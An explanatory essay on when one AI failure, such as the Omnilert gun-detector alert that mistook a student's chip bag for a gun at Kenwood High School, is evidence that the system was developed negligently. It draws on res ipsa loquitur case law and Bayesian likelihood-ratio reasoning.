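# When a Single AI Failure Is Evidence of a Negligent Development Process

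## The question and the legal idea behind it

Even careful developers build AI systems that sometimes do something harmful or plainly wrong, so a single failure is evidence of carelessness only to the extent that careless development makes it more likely than careful development does. People often conclude from one failure that the developer was careless, and sometimes they are right. Courts have had to decide when to infer carelessness from an accident since the nineteenth century, in cases about falling objects, railway collisions and surgery. The doctrine that came out of those cases is called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

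### A false alarm at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, a 16-year-old named Taki Allen sat with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, eating Doritos after football practice. The school's cameras sent video to Gun Detect, a program the Virginia company Omnilert makes to search for objects resembling firearms. It flagged Allen. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), citing the students' later lawsuit, reports that the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image and sent it to the school district.

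The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. According to the Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) timeline, two district safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's resource officer, who called the local police precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed and searched him, and found the chip bag.

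After seeing the image, Allen told The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, "In no sort of way did that look like a gun." Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the bag's coloring and the way Allen held it, and said that even now most people would take it for a gun. A school safety director in another Maryland county that uses the same product said the technology is not a complete solution.

Most AI failures draw some version of two reactions, "they cannot have tested this" and "no system is perfect". Both are implicit claims about likelihood. If the image looked nothing like a gun, a properly tested detector would hardly ever have flagged it, so the alert is strong evidence against whoever did the testing. The alert is only weak evidence if the image would have fooled most people, because a well-tested detector could easily have made the same mistake. Showing the image to a hundred strangers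 would help show which is true, but Omnilert said its privacy policy prevented it from sharing the image.

How people describe the failure matters too. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and, as The Banner reported in November 2025, concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near hip or pocket level and held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. On this account, the software had not reacted to a bag of chips as such. Describing the event as "AI mistakes a hand at the hip, holding a shiny object, for a hand with a gun" sounds much less damning than "AI mistakes Doritos for a gun", which sounds as if nobody had tried out the system.

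### What counts as negligence

In this report, a failure is one harmful or plainly wrong output or action of an AI system, such as the 7:04 alert. An incident is a failure that caused harm, or nearly did, and that someone recorded. If the principal had seen the cancellation, the Kenwood alert would probably have been one of the thousands since 2023 that only Baltimore County staff heard about. The development process covers the choices and checks in data collection, training, evaluation, release and monitoring, so it continues after the product is sold. A defect is a shortcoming in the product itself.

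A developer is negligent if it took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken. Negligence does not require bad intent, and a bad result alone does not amount to it. It is hard to say how much care is reasonable. The best-known answer comes from the American appeals judge Learned Hand, in a case about a barge.

In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had readjusted the mooring lines. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore the evening before. Nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and the barge sank with its cargo. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) considered whether the owner was careless to leave the barge unattended. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on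 the probability that the barge would break away, the gravity of the injury if it did, and the burden of adequate precautions. Under this test, the owner must take a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss.

Hand put no figures on any of this. He reasoned that the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbor, and he accepted that a bargee sometimes has to go ashore. He ruled narrowly that in that busy wartime harbor, during the short January days, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

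Two features of the ruling apply to software. Hand did not hold the owner responsible for the barge's breaking loose, because the crew who checked the lines would have ignored the bargee's protests even if he had been aboard. He reduced the owner's recovery only for the sinking, which a man on board would have prevented. A charge of negligence therefore has to name a precaution that would have averted the harm in question. Hand's test also allows some risk by design, so a developer who takes every precaution it requires, and no others, will still see failures.

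The obvious precaution at Kenwood would have been to set a higher confidence threshold for gun alerts. That would have spared some students a false alarm, but it would also have let some guns through. Omnilert already faces a lawsuit over a gun it allegedly missed in a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025. The burden of this precaution is therefore large, and it falls partly on other students. A cancellation notice that people cannot overlook would be a much smaller burden. The inspector general found that a user who zoomed in on the image on a phone could miss the text message cancelling the alert, and the principal had paused the video to enlarge the picture. By Hand's test, the notice looks like a better ground for complaint than the misread image. It is less clear who was at fault for the notice, since the inspector general also wanted school staff to use Omnilert's app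 instead of relying on text messages.

### Defect, training, evaluation, negligence

Someone who says "they cannot have tested this" is usually claiming at once that the product has a defect, that the training was flawed, that the evaluation was flawed, and that the developer was negligent. Each of these claims can be true while the next is false.

The cancellation notice shows that a product can have a defect even when nothing went wrong in training. Better training images for Omnilert's gun-detection software would not have made a text message easier to see on a phone.

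Training can be flawed even when evaluation is sound. Suppose a developer trains a gun detector almost entirely on daytime footage. Before release, the developer tests it after dark, finds it unreliable, and sells it with a clear written restriction to daytime use. A school runs it at night anyway, and it flags an umbrella as a gun. It would be wrong to infer from this error that nobody tested the product, because the developer's evaluation had found and measured the gap left by the training.

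An evaluation can also be flawed without the developer being negligent. Suppose a developer tests its detector on the best collection of images then available, which shows thousands of people holding phones, keys and snacks. Hardly anyone in the collection is wearing gloves, but nobody in the industry has noticed this yet, and gloves turn out to confuse the detector. A reasonable developer's evaluation would have missed the problem too. Once the first glove failure is widely known, however, a test without gloves becomes hard to defend, and an identical failure a year later is much stronger evidence of carelessness.

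A failure need not even mean that the product has a defect. Omnilert says its system worked as designed at Kenwood because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. This defense has some merit, since a detector can reasonably flag too much when people review its findings. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools over two years, fewer than 1 percent called for notifying the police. Some of the others involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look, though the students' lawsuit counts them all as false positives. A false alert from such a system may be a normal result of its design, but whether that design is good when alerts can bring armed officers is a separate question.

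A developer can also be negligent without causing a failure, if it skips its tests and gets lucky. Failure and negligence are therefore only loosely related. *Omnilert*, a web page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the four teenagers, lists negligence as one of several allegations in the suit they brought in November 2026.

### The barrel of flour

*Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), decided by the Court of Exchequer, is the law's standard example of an accident that is itself evidence of negligence. In *The Law of Falling Objects*, Webb (2007) pieced together the case's history from law reports and newspapers. On July 18, 1863, Joseph Byrne was walking past flour dealer Abel Boadle's shop on Scotland Road in Liverpool when a barrel of flour fell from an upper window onto his shoulder. The injury left him permanently lame, and he sued for £700.

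Byrne could not say what Boadle's men had done wrong. He did not remember being hit. One bystander had not seen the barrel until it struck Byrne, and another saw it falling but did not know why. The trial judge dismissed the case because he found no evidence of negligence, but he had the jury assess damages, which it set at £50, in case a higher court disagreed.

On appeal, Boadle's lawyer, Charles Russell, argued that there was no evidence against Boadle unless the accident itself was evidence. Chief Baron Pollock, the head of the court, replied that there are "certain cases of which it may be said res ipsa loquitur" and that this seemed to be one. Russell said that the facts were consistent with Boadle's men having used the utmost care, and that the law does not presume that a man has done wrong. All four judges found for Byrne.

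The judges had two reasons. The first was that negligence was the probable cause. Baron Bramwell said that accidents like this have a cause, "and in general that cause is negligence"; Pollock went further and said that a barrel could not roll out of a warehouse without some negligence. The second was that Boadle could find out what had happened in his storeroom and had offered the jury no explanation. Pollock thought it preposterous to make Byrne, the injured man, call witnesses from the warehouse. Someone hurt by an AI system is in roughly Byrne's position, because the developer keeps the training records and test results. The injured person's lack of access to these records is a reason to demand an explanation, but it does not make negligence more probable. It supports a conclusion of negligence only if the developer could explain the failure and does not.

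Pollock and Baron Channell both said that many accidents are not, by themselves, evidence of negligence. English courts had already presumed negligence in some cases where passengers were hurt on railways and stagecoaches, and *Byrne* extended the idea to a passer-by. Two years later, during argument in *Scott v The London and St. Katherine Docks Company*, where falling bags had hit a man, the court heard that a ship sinking at sea is as consistent with care as with negligence, but a ship sinking in a dock is evidence of negligence. The difference is that well-kept ships sometimes sink at sea but seldom in a dock.

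### The three conditions and what follows from them

American courts later turned the idea into a test. Under the traditional version, which New York State Courts' *Res Ipsa Loquitur (Inference of Negligence in Civil Proceedings)* sets out, the injured person has to show that:

1. the event was of a kind that ordinarily does not occur unless someone was negligent;
2. something within the defendant's exclusive control caused it;
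3. no voluntary act of the injured person contributed to it.

Only the requirement about the kind of event bears on whether anyone was negligent. The other two connect the probable negligence to this defendant rather than someone else. For that reason, New York's judges do not read "exclusive control" literally. A manufacturer can meet this requirement even after the product has left its hands, provided it had control when the alleged negligence occurred. The injured person need not rule out every other explanation, but must make them unlikely enough that "the greater probability lies at defendant's door". A claim over an injury on a subway escalator failed this test because about 10,000 people a week used the station, and any of them might have damaged the escalator or jammed something into it.

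A plaintiff who meets the conditions can still lose. Webb distinguishes three views of what the doctrine does: it permits the jury to infer negligence, it requires the jury to find negligence unless the defendant produces contrary evidence, or it shifts the whole burden of proof to the defendant. Most American jurisdictions take the permissive view. In New York, a jury that finds all three conditions met may infer negligence but need not, and the defendant can offer any evidence that casts doubt on the inference. A plaintiff can win on the circumstantial proof without a jury verdict only in the rarest cases.

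California is initially stricter on defendants. Under the jury instruction in the Judicial Council of California's *Special Doctrines* (2025), proof of the three conditions creates a presumption of negligence, and a defendant who offers no evidence loses on that issue. Once the defendant produces evidence that could support a finding of due care, the presumption disappears. The jury then weighs all the evidence as usual and may still infer negligence from the accident.

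At Kenwood, Allen was only eating and did nothing to cause the alert. The control condition is harder to meet. Omnilert's software flagged the image and its own reviewers confirmed the alert, but police drew their guns only after a principal and a police precinct had acted on an alert that had already been cancelled. The case against Omnilert meets the control condition fairly well for the false alert, but a claim about the armed stop has the escalator problem, because too many other people were involved.

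The remaining requirement is that such an event ordinarily does not occur without negligence. The later Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, words this somewhat differently. Pollock could rely on what any Liverpool juror knew about barrels. Jurors have no comparable experience with gun detectors, but the New York guide allows expert testimony to fill such gaps. An expert on the Kenwood alert would need to know how often carefully developed detectors let such an image through, how often carelessly developed ones do, and how common carelessness is among the companies that sell them. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, combines those three numbers into the probability that the detector was carelessly developed.

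## How to calculate what one failure shows

The calculation is easiest to follow with counts. The law professor David Kaye (1979), in *Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur*, imagined an operation that is dangerous even in good hands. One surgeon in ten performs it negligently. Negligent surgeons injure 90 percent of their patients, and careful surgeons injure 80 percent. Over 1,000 operations, those percentages give the following results:

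| | Injured patients | Unharmed patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent surgeon | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Careful surgeon | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| All operations | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

An injured patient is one of the 810 in the first column. Negligent surgeons operated on 90 of them, so the probability that this patient's surgeon was negligent is 90/810, or about 0.11. Before the injury was known, that probability was 0.10. The injury is therefore almost no evidence of negligence, even though negligent surgeons injure nine patients out of ten.

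People who take that 90 percent for the probability of negligence commit the inverse fallacy. They mistake the probability of the injury given negligence (90 of the 100 operations in the top row) for the probability of negligence given the injury (90 of the 810 in the first column).

Now suppose the operation is safer, and careful surgeons injure only 10 percent of their patients. They then account for 90 injuries instead of 720. Negligent surgeons still account for 90, so the probability that a surgeon who injured a patient was negligent rises to 0.50. The increase comes entirely from the careful surgeons' lower injury rate, since the proportion of negligent surgeons and their injury rate are unchanged.

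### From counts to odds

The same steps work with probabilities. Write N for negligence, R for reasonable care and I for injury, and write P(I | N) for the probability of injury given negligence. To get the share of all operations that are both negligent and injurious, multiply the share that are negligent by the injury rate among them, and do the same for the careful ones:

P(N and I) = P(N) × P(I | N) = 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

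P(R and I) = P(R) × P(I | R) = 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

Every injury falls into one of these two groups, so the overall probability of injury, P(I), is their sum, 0.81. The probability of negligence given injury is the negligent group's share of that sum:

P(N | I) = P(N) × P(I | N) / [P(N) × P(I | N) + P(R) × P(I | R)] = 0.09 / 0.81 = 0.11

This is Bayes's theorem. P(N) is the probability of negligence before we account for the injury (the prior), and P(N | I) is the probability after we do (the posterior).

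A second form is easier to use. P(R | I), the probability that the surgeon was careful given the injury, has the same denominator. Dividing P(N | I) by P(R | I) therefore cancels the denominator and leaves

P(N | I) / P(R | I) = [P(N) / P(R)] × [P(I | N) / P(I | R)]

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the dangerous operation the prior odds of negligence are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. The posterior odds are 1.125 to 9, which is 1 to 8, or a probability of 0.11 again. In the safer operation the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.10, or 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. (Kaye divides the other way round and calls the result f. His small values of f are large likelihood ratios here.)

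The likelihood ratio depends only on the relative size of the two probabilities, both of which can be tiny. In *Modeling Relevance*, Lempert (1977) gave the example of an assault trial where the defendant is a heroin addict. Suppose one in 500 assailants is an addict, compared with one in 1,000 people who never assault anyone. The defendant's addiction then doubles the odds of guilt, even though hardly any assailants are addicts. If addiction were equally common in both groups, the ratio would be one and the evidence would be irrelevant. Lempert proposed a ratio different from one as the mathematical meaning of relevance in evidence law.

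### Where the prior comes from

Kaye describes the prior as the best estimate of negligence from everything in the case except the injury and the argument based on it. It can start from the base rate, which for a surgeon is how common malpractice is among local surgeons. The surgeon's training and record can then raise or lower the estimate, as can the hour of the operation if surgeons make more mistakes late in a shift. The adjusted estimate is a degree of belief rather than a frequency anyone could count, and lawyers and statisticians disagree about whether a court should rest a verdict on it.

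Ignoring the base rate is called base-rate neglect, and it can reverse a conclusion. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of a manual for judges, gives the example of blood found at a crime scene. The blood is type A, like the defendant's and that of 42 percent of people. A match is certain if the blood is the defendant's and has a probability of 0.42 if it came from someone else, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.4. If the other evidence leaves the odds even, the match raises the probability that the blood is the defendant's to 0.70. If the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 10, the match raises that probability only to 0.19.

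*Legal Probabilism* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the opposite mistake, the defense attorney's fallacy. Suppose a defendant matches traces that 5 percent of people would match by coincidence. His lawyer argues that about 500 people in a town of 10,000 would match, so the chance that he left the traces is only 1 in 500 and the match is worthless. The lawyer's conclusion is wrong because the match raised that chance twentyfold, from 1 in 10,000, and further evidence could raise it more. Dismissing an AI failure because "no system is perfect" can be the same mistake. Every developer's systems are imperfect, but that is no reason to disregard a failure that carelessness makes twenty times more likely.

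### Two operations in Oregon

In 1964 Brannon went into an Oregon hospital to have a tumor removed from his chest. The surgeon, James Wood, found that the supposed tumor was a pouch in the membrane around the spinal cord and cut it out. Several hours later Brannon was bleeding heavily from the opening in his spine. Wood tried clips, a clotting gelatin and a sponge. When those failed, he packed the opening with Surgicel, a material that swells when wet. The bleeding stopped, but the packing pressed on Brannon's spinal cord and paralyzed him from the waist down. A jury found for Wood, and Brannon appealed because the trial judge had refused to instruct the jurors on res ipsa loquitur.

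In *Brannon v. Wood*, several doctors testified that the injury was very rare. Rodman (1968), writing for the Oregon Supreme Court, held that this was not enough. The relevant question about the injury was "when it occurs, is it ordinarily the result of negligence". No doctor had testified that it was, and Brannon lost.

Rodman also described the event more narrowly. Brannon's lawyers had asked about paralysis after surgery to remove a chest tumor. Rodman asked instead about paralysis after a surgeon packs Surgicel against the spinal cord to stop extensive bleeding, because the lawyers' complaint named the packing as the negligent act. A careful surgeon is more likely to paralyze a patient when stopping a life-threatening hemorrhage beside the spinal cord than when removing a tumor without complications. The narrower description therefore raises the probability of the injury given careful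 surgery and lowers the likelihood ratio, much as the description "a hand at the hip, holding a shiny object" does for the Kenwood alert.

Three years later the same court treated rarity differently. Jack Miller damaged Diana Dacus's facial nerve while removing a growth from her middle ear, and part of her face was paralyzed. When her lawyer asked, two ear specialists agreed that this injury does not "ordinarily" occur if the surgeon takes due care. In *Dacus v. Miller*, McAllister (1971) held that this testimony was enough for res ipsa loquitur. He found it significant that four specialists, including Miller, had performed about 2,200 middle-ear operations and mentioned only one similar direct injury to the nerve. Dacus still lost because her lawyers worded their requested instruction too broadly.

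McAllister conceded in a footnote that the testimony did not indicate that negligence more likely than not caused the injury, but he still thought it implied a lack of due care. Chief Justice O'Connell disagreed. Dacus's own experts had called nerve damage an inherent risk of the operation, and O'Connell took the testimony to mean that the injury was just as likely to have come from that risk as from negligence.

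Calculating the likelihood ratio requires injury rates for both careful and negligent surgeons, but the 2,200 operations give only one rate, which is low. Suppose all 2,200 were done carefully and, as in Kaye's example, one surgeon in ten is negligent. Negligence is then the more likely explanation only if negligent surgeons cut the nerve more than nine times as often as careful ones, or more than about once in 240 operations. That is easy to believe, so McAllister may well have been right about Dacus's injury. But the testimony he relied on contained no estimate of how often negligent surgeons cut the nerve.

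The Oregon court's later language is closer to *Brannon*. A metal post-pounder had fallen on a woman's foot in a store, and the court required evidence that the defendant's negligence more likely than not caused the injury, according to Willamette Law Online's *Hagler v. Coastal Farm Holdings, Inc* (2013).

### Three readings of "ordinarily"

Both Oregon opinions quote the same requirement, that the accident be of a kind which ordinarily does not occur in the absence of negligence. Kaye blames the phrase for the contradiction, and he lists three things it could mean:

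1. The injury is rare when people take reasonable care.
2. The injury is rarer under reasonable care than under negligence, so the likelihood ratio is above one.
3. The injury is much rarer under reasonable care than under negligence, so the likelihood ratio is far above one.

In a civil case, the plaintiff must show that negligence is more likely than not, which means a posterior probability above 0.50. None of the three readings guarantees a posterior that high.

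Kaye understands the test in *Dacus* as whether the injury is rare when surgeons take care. Suppose careful surgeons injure one patient in 1,000, negligent surgeons injure two in 1,000, and one surgeon in ten is negligent. In 10,000 operations, the 9,000 by careful surgeons produce nine injuries and the 1,000 by negligent surgeons produce two. The probability of negligence after an injury is therefore only 2 in 11, or 0.18, even though the injury is very rare under care. Some lawyers might read "ordinarily does not occur" more weakly, to mean that the injury happens less than half the time. Kaye points out that this reading is worse, because a patient could then invoke the doctrine after any operation except one that goes wrong more often than not.

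An argument from rarity helped convict Sally Clark in Britain of killing her two infant sons, who died in 1996 and 1998. A pediatrician testified that the chance of two deaths from sudden infant death syndrome in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He had squared the chance of one death, 1 in 8,543, which is correct only if the two deaths were independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that genetic or environmental factors may predispose a family to such deaths. Even a correct figure would have settled little, because the jury needed to compare two explanations, and it is also extremely rare for a mother to kill two of her babies. An appeal court later reversed the conviction.

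The rate of a failure under careful practice sets the maximum likelihood ratio. Negligent surgeons cannot injure more than 100 percent of their patients, so if careful surgeons injure 80 percent, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.80, or 1.25. If careful surgeons injure one patient in 1,000, the ratio can be as high as 1,000. A failure therefore has to be rare under careful development to be strong evidence of negligence, but rarity alone does not make it strong evidence.

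A likelihood ratio above one can still leave negligence improbable, as in the dangerous operation, where a ratio of 1.125 left the probability of negligence at 0.11. Courts that require a "balance of the probabilities" in the plaintiff's favor can end up requiring only a ratio above one. Kaye thinks most of them mean that negligence must be more probable than care once the injury is known, which is the ordinary burden of proof. But some courts seem to compare the injury rates with and without negligence instead, and to assume that if the first is higher, negligence is more probable than care.

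A failure makes negligence more likely than not only if the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against negligence, so even a ratio far above one can be too low. In the safer operation, the prior was 0.10, or odds of 9 to 1 against negligence, and a ratio of 9 produced a probability of exactly 0.50. If only one surgeon in 50 were negligent, the prior odds against negligence would be 49 to 1, and a ratio of 20 would give odds of 20 to 49, or a probability of 0.29.

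That condition is exact, but Kaye did not want judges to read it to juries, because jurors would have to put numbers on all three quantities. He looked for ordinary words that would lead to the right verdict most of the time. Asking whether the risk is much higher under negligence came closest, partly because of something else the jury knows in these cases.

### Evidence that the plaintiff did not produce

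The jury also knows that the plaintiff is relying on the accident and has produced no direct evidence of what the defendant did wrong. Kaye treats this silence as a second piece of evidence and applies the theorem again:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the injury × likelihood ratio of the silence

The last term is the probability that the plaintiff would produce no direct evidence if the defendant was negligent, divided by the probability that the plaintiff would produce none if the defendant was careful.

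If witnesses and records were available, a plaintiff who could have used them to prove negligence would probably have done so. The plaintiff's silence is therefore more likely if the defendant was careful. If it is three times as likely, the last term is one third. With even prior odds, negligence is then the better explanation only if the injury is more than three times as likely under negligence as under care. In the safer operation, where the injury alone brought the odds to even, the same silence would cut the probability of negligence from 0.50 to 0.25.

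If the plaintiff had no access to further evidence, their silence is about equally likely whether or not the developer was negligent. The last term is therefore close to one and barely changes the result.

Defendants can be silent too, as Boadle was about his barrel. Kaye accepts that such silence seems to strengthen the inference when the defendant knows more about the causes, but he doubts that defendants often know more, because each side in a modern lawsuit can demand the other's documents before trial. Someone who reads about an AI failure in the news cannot demand the developer's documents, so the developer usually knows much more. Its silence is evidence of negligence only if a careful developer would have been more likely to speak. If careful companies follow privacy policies like the one Omnilert cited at Kenwood, Omnilert's refusal to share the image has a likelihood ratio near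 one.

A court might also allow the inference to encourage defendants to preserve evidence, even if the failure alone does not make negligence probable. Kaye gives the hypothetical example of commercial aircraft that often crash despite reasonable care. A court could still let juries infer negligence, to encourage airlines to install recorders that survive a crash. Allowing the inference against AI developers would likewise give them a motive to keep good logs.

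### The light aircraft

Kaye gives the example of a light plane that disappears in fair weather, after which a passenger's widow sues the pilot's estate. She argues that carefully flown light planes hardly ever crash and that crashes are somewhat more likely when the pilot makes a mistake, such as skipping part of the instrument check or taking on too little fuel. She has shown a likelihood ratio above one. But she did not call the airport employee who was dispensing fuel when the pilot took off, though she could have, which suggests that his testimony would not have helped her. Kaye thinks the jury should find for her only if crashes are far more likely when pilots are negligent.

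She might instead offer a direct estimate of the posterior probability, without a likelihood ratio. Suppose a former government crash investigator testifies that 60 percent of light-plane crashes in good weather happen because the pilot let the fuel run out. That puts the probability of negligence above 0.50, but the odds are only 1.5 to 1. If her failure to call the fuel attendant is at least 1.5 times as likely with a careful pilot as with a negligent one, the probability falls to 0.50 or below.

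In another version, the plane was last seen flying low over an island, and searchers find the wreck nose down in tidal water. A defense expert says there was a snow squall near the flight path and suggests a gust struck the plane as the pilot tried to land. Nobody can say what happened in the last minutes, so the widow's lack of direct evidence does not count against her. Kaye thinks the jury may now find for her even if negligence only moderately raises the risk of a crash. If the defense then calls the expert who trained the pilot, who describes him as a skilled flier with about 3,000 hours of experience, the prior falls and she again needs a large likelihood ratio.

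Kaye is too generous to the widow in the snow-squall version. A likelihood ratio slightly above one makes negligence more likely than not only if the prior is already close to 0.50. If one pilot in ten flies negligently in such weather, she needs a ratio above 9, whether or not anyone could have seen the crash. Kaye declined to assume that negligence is usually rare, because common practice in a trade can still fall short of reasonable care and a particular defendant may be worse than average. Those reasons support estimating the prior case by case, but his rule of thumb leaves the prior out unless the defendant brings evidence of care.

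His proposed wording has two parts. When jurors or experts can judge directly what usually causes such accidents, he would tell the jury to find for the plaintiff if a negligent act of the defendant is a more probable cause than anything else. When the argument relies on accident rates with and without care, the accident must generally be of a kind that is "substantially more unlikely to occur when reasonable care is observed". He wanted courts to drop the traditional phrase, though he conceded that the change might not alter many verdicts.

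### The calculation for an AI developer

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names res ipsa loquitur as a possible tool for AI liability. The same arithmetic applies, with the developer in place of the surgeon and the AI failure in place of the injury. All the AI figures below are illustrative.

Suppose that 200 companies sell gun detectors and that 40 of them developed theirs negligently, a base rate of 20 percent. A researcher runs the Kenwood image through all 200 detectors. If the image looks nothing like a gun, perhaps 30 of the 40 negligently developed detectors flag it, but only 8 of the 160 carefully developed ones do. The likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.05, or 15. Of the 38 detectors that flag the image, 30 were developed negligently, so the probability of negligence given a flag is 79 percent. If the image would fool most people, perhaps 36 of the 40 flag it and so do 120 of the 160. The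 likelihood ratio is then 1.2, and the probability of negligence is 36/156, or 23 percent, slightly above the base rate.

Both results are probabilities that the company was negligent. The probability that its negligence caused the alert is lower, because some negligently developed detectors would have flagged the image even if their makers had taken care. With the image that fools most people, about 30 of the 40 negligently developed detectors would have raised an alert anyway, so negligence caused only about 6 of the 156 alerts, or 4 percent. With the image that looks nothing like a gun, negligence caused about 28 of the 38 alerts, or 74 percent. The difference between the probability of negligence and the probability that it caused the alert matters in court, as it did for the barge owner, and is small only when the likelihood ratio is high.

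The table gives the probability of negligence after one failure for other illustrative values. The last column gives the likelihood ratio above which negligence is more likely than not.

| Base rate of negligence | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 10 | Likelihood ratio 100 | Ratio to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 84% | 19 |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% | 9 |
| 30% | 46% | 81% | 98% | 2.3 |
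| 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% | 1 |

Outsiders seldom know these inputs precisely. Someone who knows only that the base rate is between 5 and 30 percent and the likelihood ratio between 2 and 10 can conclude only that the probability of negligence is between 10 and 81 percent. The likelihood ratio is often easier to narrow down, for instance by giving the same input to other developers' systems, but it also depends on how heavily people use the system and on whether "the failure" means this particular error or any error. If the ratio is near 100, the base rate hardly matters, because someone who starts at 5 percent and someone who starts at 30 percent will both conclude that the developer was probably negligent.

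## Objections to inferring negligence from probabilities

### Two wordings of the rule

The American Law Institute's Restatements are summaries of American law that many courts follow. Section 328D of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, lets a jury infer that the defendant's negligence caused the harm if the event is of a kind that ordinarily does not occur without negligence, the evidence sufficiently eliminates other responsible causes, and the negligence falls within the defendant's duty to the plaintiff. Section 17 of the Restatement (Third) requires only that the accident be of a type that ordinarily happens because of negligence by "a class of actors of which the defendant is the relevant member".

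Section 328D keeps the phrase that Kaye wanted courts to drop, which an accident can satisfy merely by being rare when people take care. Kahn and Lopatka (2020), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur*, point out that the phrase would cover paralysis after an operation that paralyzes 10 percent of patients even when the surgeon is careful. Requiring the evidence to eliminate "other responsible causes" may solve this problem, depending on how broadly a court reads those words. Evidence can rule out the patient and the nurses as causes and still leave open the possibility that the surgeon was careful and the paralysis happened by chance.

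Section 17 has the better wording. It comes much closer to the posterior probability because it requires that most accidents of this type result from negligence. It also requires that the negligence caused the accident, not just that the defendant was negligent. For the gun-detector image that would fool most people, the probability of negligence was 23 percent, but the probability that negligence caused the failure was 4 percent.

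Like some of the courts that Kaye discussed, Kahn and Lopatka treat two different comparisons as the same. They first say that a court should compare the probability of the injury under negligence with its probability under care. They then restate this as asking whether negligence is more probable than care, given that the injury happened. The two comparisons are certain to give the same answer only if negligence and care were equally probable before taking the injury into account.

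A particular accident may also have features that most accidents of its type lack. The official comments on section 17 discuss an airplane that crashes during a large storm. Storms can produce wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can bring down even a well-flown plane, and the comments leave the jury to weigh that possibility. Twerski, in *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, doubts that such a case should usually reach a jury. He argues that the plaintiff has only a generalization about plane crashes, while the airline has hard evidence about the weather that day, and that jurors can only speculate when they weigh one against the other. He thinks the generalization should not suffice if the airline's evidence puts it in serious doubt, even if that evidence does not disprove negligence.

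A storm weakens the case against the airline only if it raises the crash rate of careful flights by a larger factor than that of negligent ones. Suppose the prior odds of negligence are 1 to 9 and a crash in fair weather is 90 times as likely under negligence. After such a crash, the posterior odds are 10 to 1. If a storm makes careful flights ten times as likely to crash and doesn't change the risk for negligent ones, a crash is only 9 times as likely under negligence, and the posterior odds are even. If negligent flights also crash ten times as often in storms, the odds stay at 10 to 1.

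Twerski's rule therefore works well when evidence shows the other cause was present, as a recording of wind shear near the runway would. It favors a defendant too much when the defendant shows only that the other cause was possible. Omnilert's remark about the lighting at Kenwood shows only that lighting was a possible cause. School cameras film in poor light every evening, and a badly tested detector would probably perform worse in it than a well-tested one.

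### Whether to tell the jury

American judges routinely tell jurors that they may rely on circumstantial evidence. A common example is that if someone comes indoors in a wet raincoat, jurors may conclude that it is raining. Kahn and Lopatka ask why jurors then need a separate instruction that they may infer negligence from an accident.

The usual justification for a special instruction on res ipsa loquitur is that it clears up confusion. Many judges also tell jurors that the mere happening of an accident raises no presumption of negligence, and some jurors may think this forbids them from inferring negligence from the accident at all. Kahn and Lopatka suspect that the special instruction works by biasing jurors instead. A judge who singles out one inference can seem to recommend it, and the instruction gives jurors a ready-made story in which the defendant controlled the thing that did the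 harm. Almost all requests for the instruction come from plaintiffs. Melvin Belli, a famous plaintiffs' lawyer, called the doctrine a crutch for weak cases and repeated its name to juries as often as he could.

To test whether the special instruction clarifies the decision or biases people against defendants, Kahn and Lopatka recruited adults online and asked each to decide one written case. About half received the special instruction along with the standard ones. One case strongly favored the plaintiff, whose SUV caught fire the day after he collected it from a body shop that had replaced its fuel lines. A second strongly favored the defendant, and a third could reasonably have gone either way. If the instruction clarifies, it should reduce mistaken verdicts for the body shop, and if it biases, it should increase mistaken verdicts against the defendant in the second case.

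In two of the three cases, plaintiffs won more often with the instruction, but the results neither established bias nor ruled it out. They also showed no sign that the instruction reduces confusion. Kahn and Lopatka conclude that the instruction has no benefit and is at best meaningless. Their results do not support such a strong conclusion, because an experiment that cannot settle whether there is bias may also be unable to detect a modest gain in clarity. The participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors can correct one another.

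### The unknown base rate

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI developers are negligent. Even a complete count would not settle which group's rate of negligence to apply to a particular developer, because every developer belongs to many groups and negligence may be common in one and rare in another. Section 17 refers to a "class of actors" without defining which actors it includes.

Hunt and Mostyn (2019), in *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding*, take an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes. A postmaster could use figures for all customers to estimate the probability that Keynes would mail a letter without a stamp. Keynes, who knew his own habits, thought those figures had almost no bearing on the question. Hunt, a statistician, and Mostyn, an English judge, think a judge should reason more like Keynes than like the postmaster, because a judge hears detailed evidence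 about the people involved. A court that has seen a developer's test records also has such detailed evidence, whereas someone who has only read about the failure in the news is closer to the postmaster.

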